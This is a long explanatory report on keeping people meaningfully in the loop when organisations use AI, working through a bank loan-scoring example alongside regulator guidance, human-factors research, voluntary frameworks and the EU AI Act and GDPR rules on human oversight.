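# Integrating AI into organisations: recommended practices and whether they keep people meaningfully in the loop

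## What it means to keep a person in the loop

Human oversight of AI is supervision by people who have the authority to influence what an AI system does or what follows from it. Nearly all the governments, regulators, standards bodies and companies that publish guidance on using AI in organisations ask for this oversight, often calling it "human in the loop". The term can describe many arrangements, including some in which the person has no effect on the outcome.

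Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score personal loan applications and recommend a decision, which a loan officer then signs. One officer opens the file, sees that the applicant's income dipped last year because she was on parental leave, and grants the loan against the system's recommendation. Another officer has ninety applications to clear by the end of the day, a screen that shows only the score and two buttons, and a manager who wants a written justification for every departure from the score. He signs what the system recommends. The bank records both officers' decisions the same way, as cases that a person reviewed and decided.

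In *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, also uses a loan officer as an example. It adds that a decision still falls under the rules on automated decisions if a person merely rubber-stamps it, meaning they approve the AI output without assessing whether it is right.

*Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's 2026 report on automated recruitment, records that most of the employers the ICO dealt with believed their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested otherwise. In one case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The recruiting manager has been trained to review all the scores, but she reads the green candidates first, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections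 as solely automated. The manager makes real decisions about some candidates but has no real influence over what happens to those the tool marks red.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, is one cause of rubber-stamping. Rubber-stamping can also happen without it, as when an officer has no time and signs without believing the score. Automation bias can also affect an officer who reads the whole file, leading him to discount what he found in it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the bias is especially likely when a system works well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks.

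### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, name three traditional models of oversight, any of which the bank could adopt. With a human in the loop, an AI output takes effect only after a person has acted on it, so no letter leaves the bank until the officer signs it. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. The bank's system would grant and refuse loans while an officer watched a dashboard from which she could stop it. With a human in command, people decide whether, when and for what to use the AI, but don't necessarily see each output. The bank's management might let the system score personal loans but not mortgages.

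These models specify a person's position in a process. Xie and Cullen object that oversight also depends on whether people recognise when judgement is needed. They propose teaching oversight as a general human capacity at every level of education, but the proposal is theoretical and has not yet been validated empirically. Their objection holds without it, since both loan officers were in the loop.

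*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, in which a person halts, changes or overrides single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone follows the system across many cases and recalibrates, redesigns or retrains it. In the paper's hospital examples, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, while a system designer checks whether the model's performance drifts over time. The paper adds a compliance layer, in which an officer enforces legal and contractual duties.

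Reviewing individual decisions and monitoring the system's overall results are separate jobs, and neither can replace the other. A loan officer who reads every file carefully still cannot tell that the system refuses applicants from one district twice as often as similar applicants elsewhere. An analyst can find that pattern in the aggregate figures, but this does not help the person the bank turned down this morning. The ICO assigns the decision about whether to use the system at all to senior management, who should sign off its intended use. The organisation should also document from the start whether the AI is there to support human decisions or to make them.

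How much influence the officer has usually depends on two organisations, the provider that develops the AI system and the deployer that uses it, here the bank. The provider largely determines what the officer's screen can show and whether it has an override button. The bank decides how many files she gets and what happens to her when she uses the button. Either organisation can undo what the other has done. For example, the ICO's earlier study of recruitment tools noted that many providers had not designed or marketed their suitability scores for making decisions, and its later findings suggest that employers used them to make decisions anyway.

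A person's place in the loop is harder to define with AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps using tools such as databases, email or a command line. A lending agent might write to the applicant for missing payslips, query a credit register, work out an offer and send it. Because the agent takes several actions instead of producing a single output for approval, the bank has to choose the step at which it must stop until a person approves. Gaube and colleagues consider older knowledge about supervising machines still relevant but no longer sufficient, partly because some systems now act on their own across multiple steps.

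### Where the problem comes from

That older knowledge comes from chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. The classic statement is *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). She observed that designers who consider the human operator unreliable, and automate as much as they can, still leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the operator often has little support for doing them. The two most common are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

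Monitoring and taking over are both harder than they look. Vigilance studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. A standard countermeasure was to make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The loan officer's signature has the same weakness. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced. The operator also needs to understand what the process is currently doing, and that takes time. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this understanding.

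Bainbridge called it an impossible task for an operator to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than the operator. If the computer weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria, nobody can follow its reasoning in real time. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate to begin with, it is unclear why it should override the computer's decision.

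Unlike a reactor fault, a bank loan application can wait while someone reads it, so the officer's shortage of time comes from staffing, and more staff could fix it. The officer may also know things the system does not, such as the parental leave. The argument about checking is therefore strongest when the reviewer has only the system's own inputs. The ICO reaches nearly the same conclusion from data protection law, saying that a review may not be meaningful enough if reviewers can only use the data the system used.

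Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) offered designers a way to decide what to automate, and how far, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They divided work into four functions, each of which can be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. For example, a bank could let software collect payslips and compute the score, leave the decision to a loan officer, and let software send the letter. They held that automation changes what people do as well as reducing their work, so they judged a design by its effects on mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and the loss of skill.

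The ten-step scale that Parasuraman and colleagues used runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Most arguments about keeping a person in the loop concern the middle of the scale. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At step six, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion and then acts. If a loan officer does nothing, no loan goes out at step five, but every loan the computer suggested goes out at step six.

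The scale has worked less well as a tool for prediction. In a reply to Kaber, a fellow human-factors researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. A level of automation specifies who acts first and who can stop whom, but it doesn't ensure that the bank's officer will notice a bad score.

### Six conditions for meaningful involvement

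Meaningful human involvement depends on more than a person's position. The person must be able to change the outcome and have the information, competence, time and authority to do so. Regulators and scholars have each worked out part of what this requires.

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, sets out five criteria for meaningful human involvement. The UK GDPR is the country's general data protection law. ADM, or automated decision-making, means taking a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person without meaningful human involvement. The ICO took comments on the draft until 29 May 2026. This section uses the guidance as a regulator's account of what involvement consists of, and leaves aside its legal force and the tests in other laws.

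On the scholars' side, Sterz and colleagues, a group from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. An oversight person is effective, they argue, if and only if four things hold:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option", and so is an override that the organisation by default ignores.
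- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help.
- Self-control: the person can decide on any available course and follow it through, which exhaustion or a job too dull to hold anyone's attention can prevent.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

The first three conditions are also their definition of moral responsibility, so a bank does not make an officer morally responsible by having them sign off without the required power or knowledge. Gaube and colleagues describe the result as an illusion of human control, in which people are given responsibility for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

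The six conditions below combine these accounts. The list is a synthesis: neither the regulator nor the scholars give it in this form.

| The person... | Regulator | Scholarship |
|---|---|---|
| 1. can act before the decision takes effect | ICO draft: involvement must come while the outcome can still change | Part of causal power in Sterz and colleagues |
| 2. sees the relevant evidence | ICO draft: takes into account the relevant data and factors | Epistemic access |
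| 3. is competent to judge it | ICO draft: suitable training and qualification | An aid to the four conditions, not one of them |
| 4. has enough time | Not among the draft's five criteria | Time pressure in Sterz and colleagues; available time in Gaube and colleagues |
| 5. has authority to change the outcome | ICO draft: discretion and authority to alter the decision | Causal power |
| 6. is not penalised for using it | Older ICO guidance, not the draft's five criteria | Deterrents to overriding in Sterz and colleagues |

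Sterz and colleagues count reversing a faulty decision as oversight, whereas the ICO wants the person involved before the organisation applies the decision to anyone. The ICO's stricter standard is better for single decisions, since an applicant who needed the money in March gains little from a reversal in May. An officer on the loop meets that standard only if she can stop a refusal before it goes out.

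Competence is on the list because a bank can recruit and train for it, and can check whether it has done so. Sterz and colleagues leave it out of their definition because they already require knowledge and self-control, which a competent person is more likely to have.

The most obvious omission from the draft's criteria, which the ICO describes as non-exhaustive, is time. An officer with full training and authority may still be unable to weigh a file in forty seconds. Sterz and colleagues observe that having only a few seconds to react can deprive a person of knowledge, and that in extreme cases, where the option to override lasts only an instant, the lack of time also removes causal power.

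The last condition is the easiest to breach by accident. Under the ICO's older guidance, reviewers must be confident that they will not suffer for overriding the system, and policies and training alone cannot create that confidence. Sterz and colleagues suggest that even without the threat of a reprimand, people who must file a report after each override may let an output stand when they doubt they could explain the change well, although having to explain themselves can also make people more attentive. The manager in the loan example made this mistake by asking for reasons only when an officer departed from the score. The ICO would have reviewers trained to explain acceptances as well as rejections, so that accepting an output is no longer the easier option.

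Two of the scholars' conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, have no row of their own in the table. An officer might have everything the table lists and still let her mind wander, or not care. Organisations cannot supply attention and good intentions directly, but they may be able to influence both through the job itself. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study built on co-design workshops, links a stimulating task and some autonomy to self-control, and argues that motivating, satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely. The six conditions cover what an organisation can give a reviewer, so the organisation has to look at the reviewer's decisions to learn what she does with it.

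## What published guidance tells organisations to do

Governments, standards bodies and consultancies have published a large body of advice on using AI at work, most of it voluntary. It repeatedly recommends the same few tasks, nearly always including human oversight. It covers much less about what the people responsible for oversight need to do it, for example what a loan officer needs to oversee a bank's loan-scoring system.

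### Eight practices that recur

Published guidance recommends that organisations keep an inventory of their AI uses, name an owner, assess risks, test before launch, provide human oversight, train staff, monitor, and have a way of handling incidents. Australia's National AI Centre (2025) explains these tasks for ordinary businesses in *Guidance for AI adoption*. It published a short version for organisations that are new to AI and a long one for governance and technical staff. The copies online in July 2026 were still dated October 2025.

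The bank would start with a register of its AI systems. The National AI Centre says each entry should list the accountable person and the system's purpose, known limitations, training and testing data, test results, risks and review dates. The register should also cover AI built into other products, such as human resources software, which the bank could easily overlook. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise asks for an inventory, resourced according to the organisation's risk priorities.

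The next step is to assign responsibility for AI. The National AI Centre recommends putting one senior leader in charge of AI overall and making a specific person accountable for each system. In its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* for departments and other public bodies, the UK Government (2025) asks for a senior responsible owner on each project.

Under the Australian guidance, organisations assess risk separately for each use of an AI product. For example, drafting marketing emails with ChatGPT and assessing job applications with it need separate checks. The examples of higher risk include a bank that lets an AI system decide home loans. In the long version, organisations also consider what would happen if they did not deploy the system, which risk assessments can easily omit.

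Before launch, the bank would write down the pass criteria and either run the tests or ask the supplier for its methods and results. The accountable person would then authorise deployment in writing, with reasons, so a person has control over deployment before any loan officer is in the loop.

After launch, the bank would keep monitoring the system's performance, because a system that worked well last month can behave differently after further training. It would also investigate what goes wrong. The National AI Centre counts reporting near misses as good practice, and both it and the UK Government want a fallback so that essential work can continue without the AI. The fallback also matters for oversight, because staff can't realistically switch the scoring system off if the bank has no other way to process applications.

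The publishers of these documents drew on one another, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The eight practices they all recommend may reflect shared drafting as much as shared experience of what works. The National AI Centre aligned its practices with NIST's framework and with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard. NIST publishes a table matching items in its framework to clauses of that standard. The 2026 guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) cross-references about 20 other frameworks, according to the law firm Freshfields.

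In the 2025 Responsible AI Index, a survey cited by the National AI Centre, 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI performance, but only 29% had implemented the relevant practices.

### Frameworks for managing AI

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, its AI Risk Management Framework, groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each function is divided into numbered items. NIST's website still carried this version in July 2026. Two of the items deal directly with human oversight. GOVERN 3.2 calls for policies that "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities" for oversight and for human-AI configurations, meaning how people and systems share the work (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-3.2*). MAP 3.5 calls for organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight (reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MAP-3.5*).

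The bank could satisfy both items and still leave the officer with ninety applications to clear by the end of the day. It could write and file a policy that makes him responsible for reviewing scores and defines the review as a signature. The requirement to assess the process gives a conscientious bank a reason to find out whether the signature achieves anything, but the item doesn't specify what the bank should look for.

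According to NIST's background text to MAP 3.5, systems have moved from supporting decisions towards making them with limited human input. One of NIST's suggested actions, as listed by the US privacy organisation EPIC, is to work with outside experts on how to set up oversight tasks, "taking into account sources of cognitive bias". A bank that worked only from the two numbered items would miss this advice, which addresses automation bias.

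ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and processes through which an organisation runs its AI work, and it applies to organisations of any size. The European edition that ISO/IEC (2026) list for March 2026 still contains the 2023 text. The same bodies are preparing a separate document on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, and published a draft in November 2025 that was open for comment until 16 February 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2025). A European counterpart, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is further behind. The draft, which includes a part on human oversight, appeared on 30 July 2026. CEN/CENELEC, the European standards organisations behind it, intend it mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it may help the provider who designs the loan officer's screen more than the manager who sets her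 workload.

The OECD (2026) built its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on a procedure it already recommends to multinational companies for other harms. It recommends that enterprises write responsible conduct into their policies, identify actual and potential harms, prevent or reduce them, track the results, report on what they did, and provide remedies where appropriate. The OECD says that all its member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance, which is voluntary for companies.

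The fourth step, tracking the results of safeguards, is the most useful for the bank. If the bank counts loan officers' review as a safeguard, it has to ask whether they ever stop a bad refusal. OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups that lobbied for a stronger text, considers the guidance useful but was disappointed that it doesn't identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment. The OECD planned an online tool for mid-2026 that would let companies compare national frameworks with the guidance, according to AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a notice from Australia's contact point for the OECD's company guidelines.

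The World Economic Forum's framework for human-led AI starts from the division of labour. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a workshop of academics, companies and regulators, summarises the framework as keeping direction-setting, judgement and accountability with people. The paper's criticism of sign-off rules and audit trails applies to most of the frameworks above. These controls assume that reviewers still have the capacity to use them, but the same reorganisation that brings in the AI may reduce that capacity. For example, if a bank moves all routine loan scoring to software, in ten years it may have no staff who have scored a loan by hand.

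### Guidance that describes the reviewer

Some government guidance says more about the human reviewer. The UK Government's Playbook tells departments to have "meaningful human control at the right stages". Where the impact or risk is high, it calls for a human in the loop who oversees and validates outputs and can "effectively identify risks and intervene", which takes both competence and authority. Its passage on data protection tells departments to design, document and assess the stages of meaningful review, and to record what additional information will inform the final decision. The last requirement raises a point similar to the ICO's doubt about reviewers who can use only the data the system used.

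The UK Government also acknowledges that human review is sometimes impossible, such as when a chatbot has to answer at once. In these cases, the Playbook calls for human control at other stages, through full testing before launch, regular checks of the live tool, and a way for users to report problems and prompt a human review.

A newer, shorter set of the UK principles, in an archived copy from July 2026, states that "Humans must validate all high-risk decisions influenced by AI". The Playbook listed such validation as one part of a plan to prevent harm. UK Government's *How-tos and resources* presents the newer material as complementing and updating the Playbook. Neither text defines validation, so even under the stricter wording, the officer who signs ninety recommendations has, on a literal reading, validated all of them.

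The Australian guidance recommends matching oversight to the system's autonomy and the stakes. Automated monitoring could be enough for a low-stakes application, while a high-stakes decision could require human review. The organisation should build in points at which people can "pause, override, roll back or shut down" the system, and anyone who oversees it should understand its capabilities and limits, how it fails and when to step in.

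Under the long version, the organisation should define and communicate "the required competencies and their authority" for each accountable person, and provide the necessary resources. This is more specific than most of the guidance, but the accountable person may not be the reviewer. At the bank, the accountable person could be the head of lending, who has all the authority she needs, while the officer who reviews the scores still has to write a justification each time he disagrees with one. The long version also makes developers responsible for building mechanisms for human control, so a deployer buying a system should find out before signing whether it has an override.

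New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation writes for a narrower audience, the staff of regulatory agencies, and its guidance places more demands on reviewers than any other government document discussed here. It says that keeping a human in the loop requires more than "having a human present". Reviewers have to understand the system well enough to question its outputs, recognise where not to trust them, and reach decisions they can defend without relying on the AI's suggestion. Because automation bias can undermine a review even when one formally exists, the Ministry wants agencies to design processes that make reviewers question outputs instead of confirming them. It also tells agencies to check periodically both how the system performs and "how human reviewers are engaging with AI".

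One of the Ministry's examples, triaging applications by risk indicators, fits poorly with this. The Ministry lists it among the lower-risk functions suited to AI, but in the ICO's recruitment case, the manager barely looked at the candidates the tool had marked red. Triage is low-risk only if someone reads the lowest-ranked files as carefully as the rest.

AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* gives organisations of every kind similar advice. It describes the same three models of oversight and advises organisations to choose among them for each system, even when two systems are technically alike. People who oversee AI need "the right knowledge, authority, and support" to intervene, and oversight should be "active and empowered, not symbolic". The Forum also recommends escalation paths, override procedures, training for the particular system, and checking that the arrangements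 remain effective.

In the United States, White House memorandum M-25-21 (2025) sets binding rules for federal agencies' use of AI. The wider American debate also distinguishes between a human reviewer's presence and their influence. FedScoop's opinion piece *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* argues that a reviewer can satisfy the requirement on paper while lacking the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. It recommends that agencies decide before deployment who may suspend a system and who is accountable for the consequences. The piece presents no data, but it addresses reviewers' time, which the government documents above hardly mention.

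### Guides from companies that sell AI

Companies that sell AI, or advice about it, publish their own guides. These show what sellers present as good practice, but sellers profit when organisations adopt more AI.

IBM's *Best practices for augmenting human intelligence with AI*, an undated page from the company's Responsible Technology Board, gives five recommendations. AI should augment human intelligence instead of replacing it. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system. Human-AI interactions should "include and balance human oversight", a broad range of people should have access to the technology, and employers should provide training and reskilling. A bank could accept all five without changing how its loan officers work. The page does not specify how much time a review takes or who may overrule the system. It refers readers to a separate IBM paper for performance indicators,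 and below the recommendations it advertises IBM's software for building AI assistants and agents.

PwC's *Human oversight* (2026), published in August by the consultancy's UK firm, is more informative because it includes a survey by the trade publication CIO.com. Of the decision-makers surveyed, 93% called oversight of AI important or critical, and 7% had it consistently embedded across their organisation. Among IT leaders, 92% were highly confident that they could override AI outputs, but only 23% were completely confident that their workforce understood AI's limitations. In 63% of organisations, the technology function was accountable for AI-supported decisions, although the consequences often fell on the business side.

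PwC doesn't publish the number of respondents alongside these figures, and it has a commercial interest in reporting large gaps that it can offer to close. The contrast between 92% and 23% still deserves attention, because respondents had little reason to understate their own staff's competence. It shows the difference between authority and competence, which are easy to conflate in a policy document.

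The guide recommends choosing deliberately where people intervene, making clear who owns decisions, looking at whole processes rather than single uses, reviewing controls as fast as the systems change, and training people's judgement as well as their technical understanding. It also reports that 53% of leaders named accuracy as the outcome that human involvement improved most, but this reflects leaders' beliefs about their own arrangements and doesn't show that their reviewers caught errors.

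### The documents against the six conditions

The table compares the passages on oversight quoted above with the six conditions for meaningful involvement. "Yes" means the publisher clearly asks for the condition. "Partly" means the wording touches on it, offers it as one option, or could cover it on a generous reading. A dash means the passages leave it out. The last column shows if the organisation must check whether its oversight works.

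| Guidance | 1. Acts before effect | 2. Sees evidence | 3. Competence | 4. Time | 5. Authority | 6. No penalty | Measures oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, GOVERN 3.2 and MAP 3.5 | – | – | – | – | Partly: "roles and responsibilities" | – | Partly: processes "assessed" |
| UK Government, Playbook | Yes: people "validate" high-risk decisions | Partly: "additional information" | Yes: "effectively identify risks" | – | Yes: "intervene" | – | Partly: "assess the stages" of review |
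| National AI Centre, Australia | Partly: review for high stakes, as an option | Partly: explainable systems "wherever possible" | Yes: "limitations and failure modes" | Partly: "necessary resources" | Yes: "override" | – | Partly: evaluates oversight requirements |
| Ministry for Regulation, New Zealand | Yes: people make the decision | Partly: decisions they can "explain and defend" | Yes: "genuinely question its outputs" | – | Yes: "authorised decision-makers" | – | Yes: how reviewers "are engaging with AI" |
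| AI Forum New Zealand | Partly: one of three models | Partly: "explanation" as a feature | Yes: "right knowledge" | – | Yes: "authority" | Partly: "support" | Yes: whether arrangements "remain effective" |
| PwC UK | – | – | Yes: "when to question" outputs | – | Partly: "clear ownership" | – | Partly: reviews of controls |
| IBM | – | – | Partly: "comprehensive employee training" | – | Partly: "agency over outcomes" | – | Indicators in a separate paper |

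Singapore's framework for AI agents (2026) has no score here because it raises the further question of when an agent must stop for approval. The section on approval rules for agents covers that question.

A few scores were close calls. The Australian guidance scores "partly" for time because a reviewer's hours could count as "necessary resources", though a bank could read that phrase as covering only software and staff numbers. The AI Forum's "support" might include protection for an officer who overrides the system, or it might mean a helpdesk. Different readings would change these two scores, but not the overall pattern.

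Of the conditions, the guidance specifies competence best. Every publisher in the table asks for some form of training or understanding, except NIST in its two items, and several list what reviewers should know. Authority is the next best specified, although the guidance often allows someone to override the system without specifying that this is the person reading the file. The first condition is clear in guidance for public bodies, whose decisions on rights need a human decision-maker, and vaguer in guidance that has to cover every kind of business.

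The guidance addresses the evidence reviewers need only indirectly. A few publishers want explainable systems or extra information, but none of the passages requires that the reviewer see the applicant's file alongside the score. The passages barely mention giving reviewers time or protecting them from penalties.

Training and formal authority cannot make up for either omission. Wu and colleagues, who set out standards for judging how work is organised, do list time alongside competence, information and authority, and they want organisations to judge human control by whether workers can actually exercise it. Their paper offers a framework, not an experiment, so it can't show that adding time to the list improves decisions. It does show that a general text can easily include time.

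As the measurement column shows, most publishers ask for some review of policies, requirements or controls. Only the two New Zealand publishers ask organisations to check the oversight itself, and only one of them, the Ministry for Regulation, asks them to check what reviewers do. A bank that followed the others' guidance could confirm every year that its oversight policy was up to date without learning that one officer had agreed with the system in every case.

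### Why the wording stays loose

The publishers have good reason to leave so much open, because one text must serve many sectors. The National AI Centre designed its practices "for flexibility", so that each organisation can fit them to its own constraints and uses. The OECD warns that its practical examples aren't an exhaustive checklist and that some won't suit a given situation. Requiring every review to last five minutes would waste a clerk's time when checking whether application forms are complete, and would allow far too little time for a contested mortgage. Wu and colleagues similarly propose a common record of how people and AI share work, with separate thresholds for each sector, because clinics, surveys and client onboarding have different needs.

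Asking too much of organisations is also a risk. When the National AI Centre consulted on its earlier standard, most industry stakeholders wanted something more accessible and streamlined, and the centre condensed ten guardrails into six practices. The survey it cites found that confidence in responsible AI had fallen among organisations with 20 to 99 employees. A small lender given a long list of precise duties might give up on the whole document, including the parts it could have managed.

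This argument justifies leaving out numbers, but not leaving out the subject altogether. A general text can require each organisation to work out how long a proper review takes, write the figure down and staff for it, which lets a clinic and a bank reach different answers. Protecting reviewers from penalties needs even less tailoring, because it is hard to think of a sector where an organisation should punish them for a well-founded override. On measurement, the Ministry for Regulation used a single sentence to ask how reviewers engage with AI, and nothing in it applies only to regulators.

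Flexible wording also leaves the decision to the party that gains most from a quick review. A bank that installed its scoring system to save staff time will be inclined to choose the faster option wherever the guidance leaves a question open. An organisation that wants real oversight therefore has to fill the gaps deliberately, starting with the two conditions its guidance is least likely to mention.

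## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

Most published guidance only recommends human oversight, but the EU's AI Act requires it for certain systems. Data protection law in the EU, the UK and California instead applies extra rules when an organisation makes an important decision about someone without real human involvement.

Data protection law gives a bank a reason to claim that a loan officer makes the final decision, even when the officer only signs off on the system's score, because the rules on automated decisions don't apply if the claim is true. The AI Act gives the bank no such reason, because the scoring system has to meet the same requirements either way.

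### Oversight as a duty: the EU AI Act

The AI Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those intended for uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment, public benefits and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a system that scores people's payment behaviour and income to support decisions on consumer credit or mortgages. The draft excludes systems for leisure or travel loans, on the grounds that these aren't essential services, and systems mainly intended to detect financial fraud. A system intended for both essential and non-essential loans is high-risk, so the bank's personal loan system almost certainly is too.

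Adding a loan officer doesn't change this, because the draft's only test is the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot alter. A provider can exempt a system that does limited work, such as sorting documents into fixed folders, and how people use the system may help show that its work is limited. But the provider can't obtain the exemption "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". A system that recommends an outcome in a specific case does more than prepare the decision, even if a person makes the final choice. A provider also can't exempt a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their economic situation, as credit scoring does.

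One of the exemptions covers systems that compare finished human decisions with past patterns, as long as they don't replace or influence those decisions without "proper human review". The European Commission interprets this as a meaningful and comprehensive review, in which the person considers the system's result together with the material behind the original assessment. The system must also give information about any discrepancy it flags. An officer who sees only a score couldn't carry out such a review. However, the Commission's description isn't part of the general oversight duty.

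That duty is in Article 14, and it falls mainly on the provider. In the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system and its interface so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

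- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to a May 2026 copy of the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The bank would also have to follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system on them. If it had reason to believe that using the system as instructed might create a risk covered by the Act, it would have to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Deployers must also monitor the system's operation, but banks can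 meet this duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, so the Act sets no limit on how many files an officer reviews in a day. "Necessary support" could include enough time and protection from penalties for overriding the system, but neither article mentions them.

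The articles also don't require a person to approve each loan. For remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by features such as their faces, Article 14 generally prohibits the deployer from acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Credit scoring has no equivalent rule. On this reading, a bank could comply with an officer on the loop if her oversight is effective.

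An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of the oversight duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on providers' quality management. The law presumes that a system conforming to a harmonised standard meets the requirements that standard covers, so a standard on human oversight would give providers a much clearer target than the word "effectively".

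According to the European Commission, the transitional rules apply these duties to a system already on the market before the cut-off date only if its design later changes significantly, but public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030. A private bank could therefore keep an unchanged scoring system for years without having to meet Article 14.

The European Commission's classification guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, still appear to be a draft. The Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a blog post from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. The guidelines aren't binding and cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements, but these don't seem to have appeared as of autumn 2026.

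### Can people do what Article 14 requires?

Article 14 relies on people to monitor a system and notice when its output is wrong. Bainbridge and other psychologists have long doubted that people can do this reliably. Knowing about automation bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. For example, an officer may remember the warning from her training and still trust the score over the payslip in front of her.

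Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW Leibniz Centre for European Economic Research, said in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". He pointed out that people don't always evaluate AI decisions well, in part because it isn't always clear how a model reached its result.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) make a more specific criticism in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, which examines the legal consequences of naming automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act mentions. They argue that the causes of this bias don't match how the Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. The provider must enable awareness of the bias and can put a warning on the loan officer's screen, but it can't reduce her ninety applications or stop her manager from asking for a justification each time she disagrees with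 the score.

The wording of the Act answers part of this criticism. Article 14 requires the provider to enable reviewers to stay aware of the bias, but it doesn't require reviewers to be free of bias or to catch every error. It describes the aim of oversight as preventing or minimising risks, particularly those that remain after the Act's other requirements have been met, so the reviewer is one safeguard among several. Article 14 also makes the provider responsible for the design, so a provider couldn't defend a system that nobody can effectively oversee by blaming the loan officer. Article 26 covers some of what the provider can't control by requiring the bank to give the officer training, authority and support.

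This reply shows that the law doesn't require the impossible, but it also makes the automation bias clause a weak requirement, because a paragraph in a user manual might be enough to make reviewers aware of the bias. Neither article expressly requires anyone to measure the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct.

What the provider must do depends on whether "effectively" refers to results or only to features. If it refers to results, the provider needs evidence that people using its interface notice bad scores. An explanation panel and an override button might be enough if it refers only to features. The first reading better fits the stated aim of reducing risk, because an override button does little to reduce risk if users have no reason to press it. The courts have not had to choose between these readings because the duties have been postponed.

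### Extra rules when nobody is really involved

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

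The word "solely" is difficult because an organisation could try to avoid the article by having someone sign off on automated decisions. In their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, the EU's data protection regulators said that token involvement does not count. They expect someone with the authority and competence to change the decision to consider all the relevant data. The National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* likewise says that routinely approving a system's recommendations is unlikely to be enough.

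In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union widened the article's reach in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score estimating how likely a person is to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency about her score. It gave her only general information about its method and argued that the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation, because the agency would deny making a decision and the lender wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

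The Court didn't specify how much reliance on a score counts as "drawing strongly" on it. In the case before it, the German court had found that an insufficient score almost always led to a refusal. Under the ruling, a credit agency's legal position depends partly on how carefully loan officers at other companies read their files.

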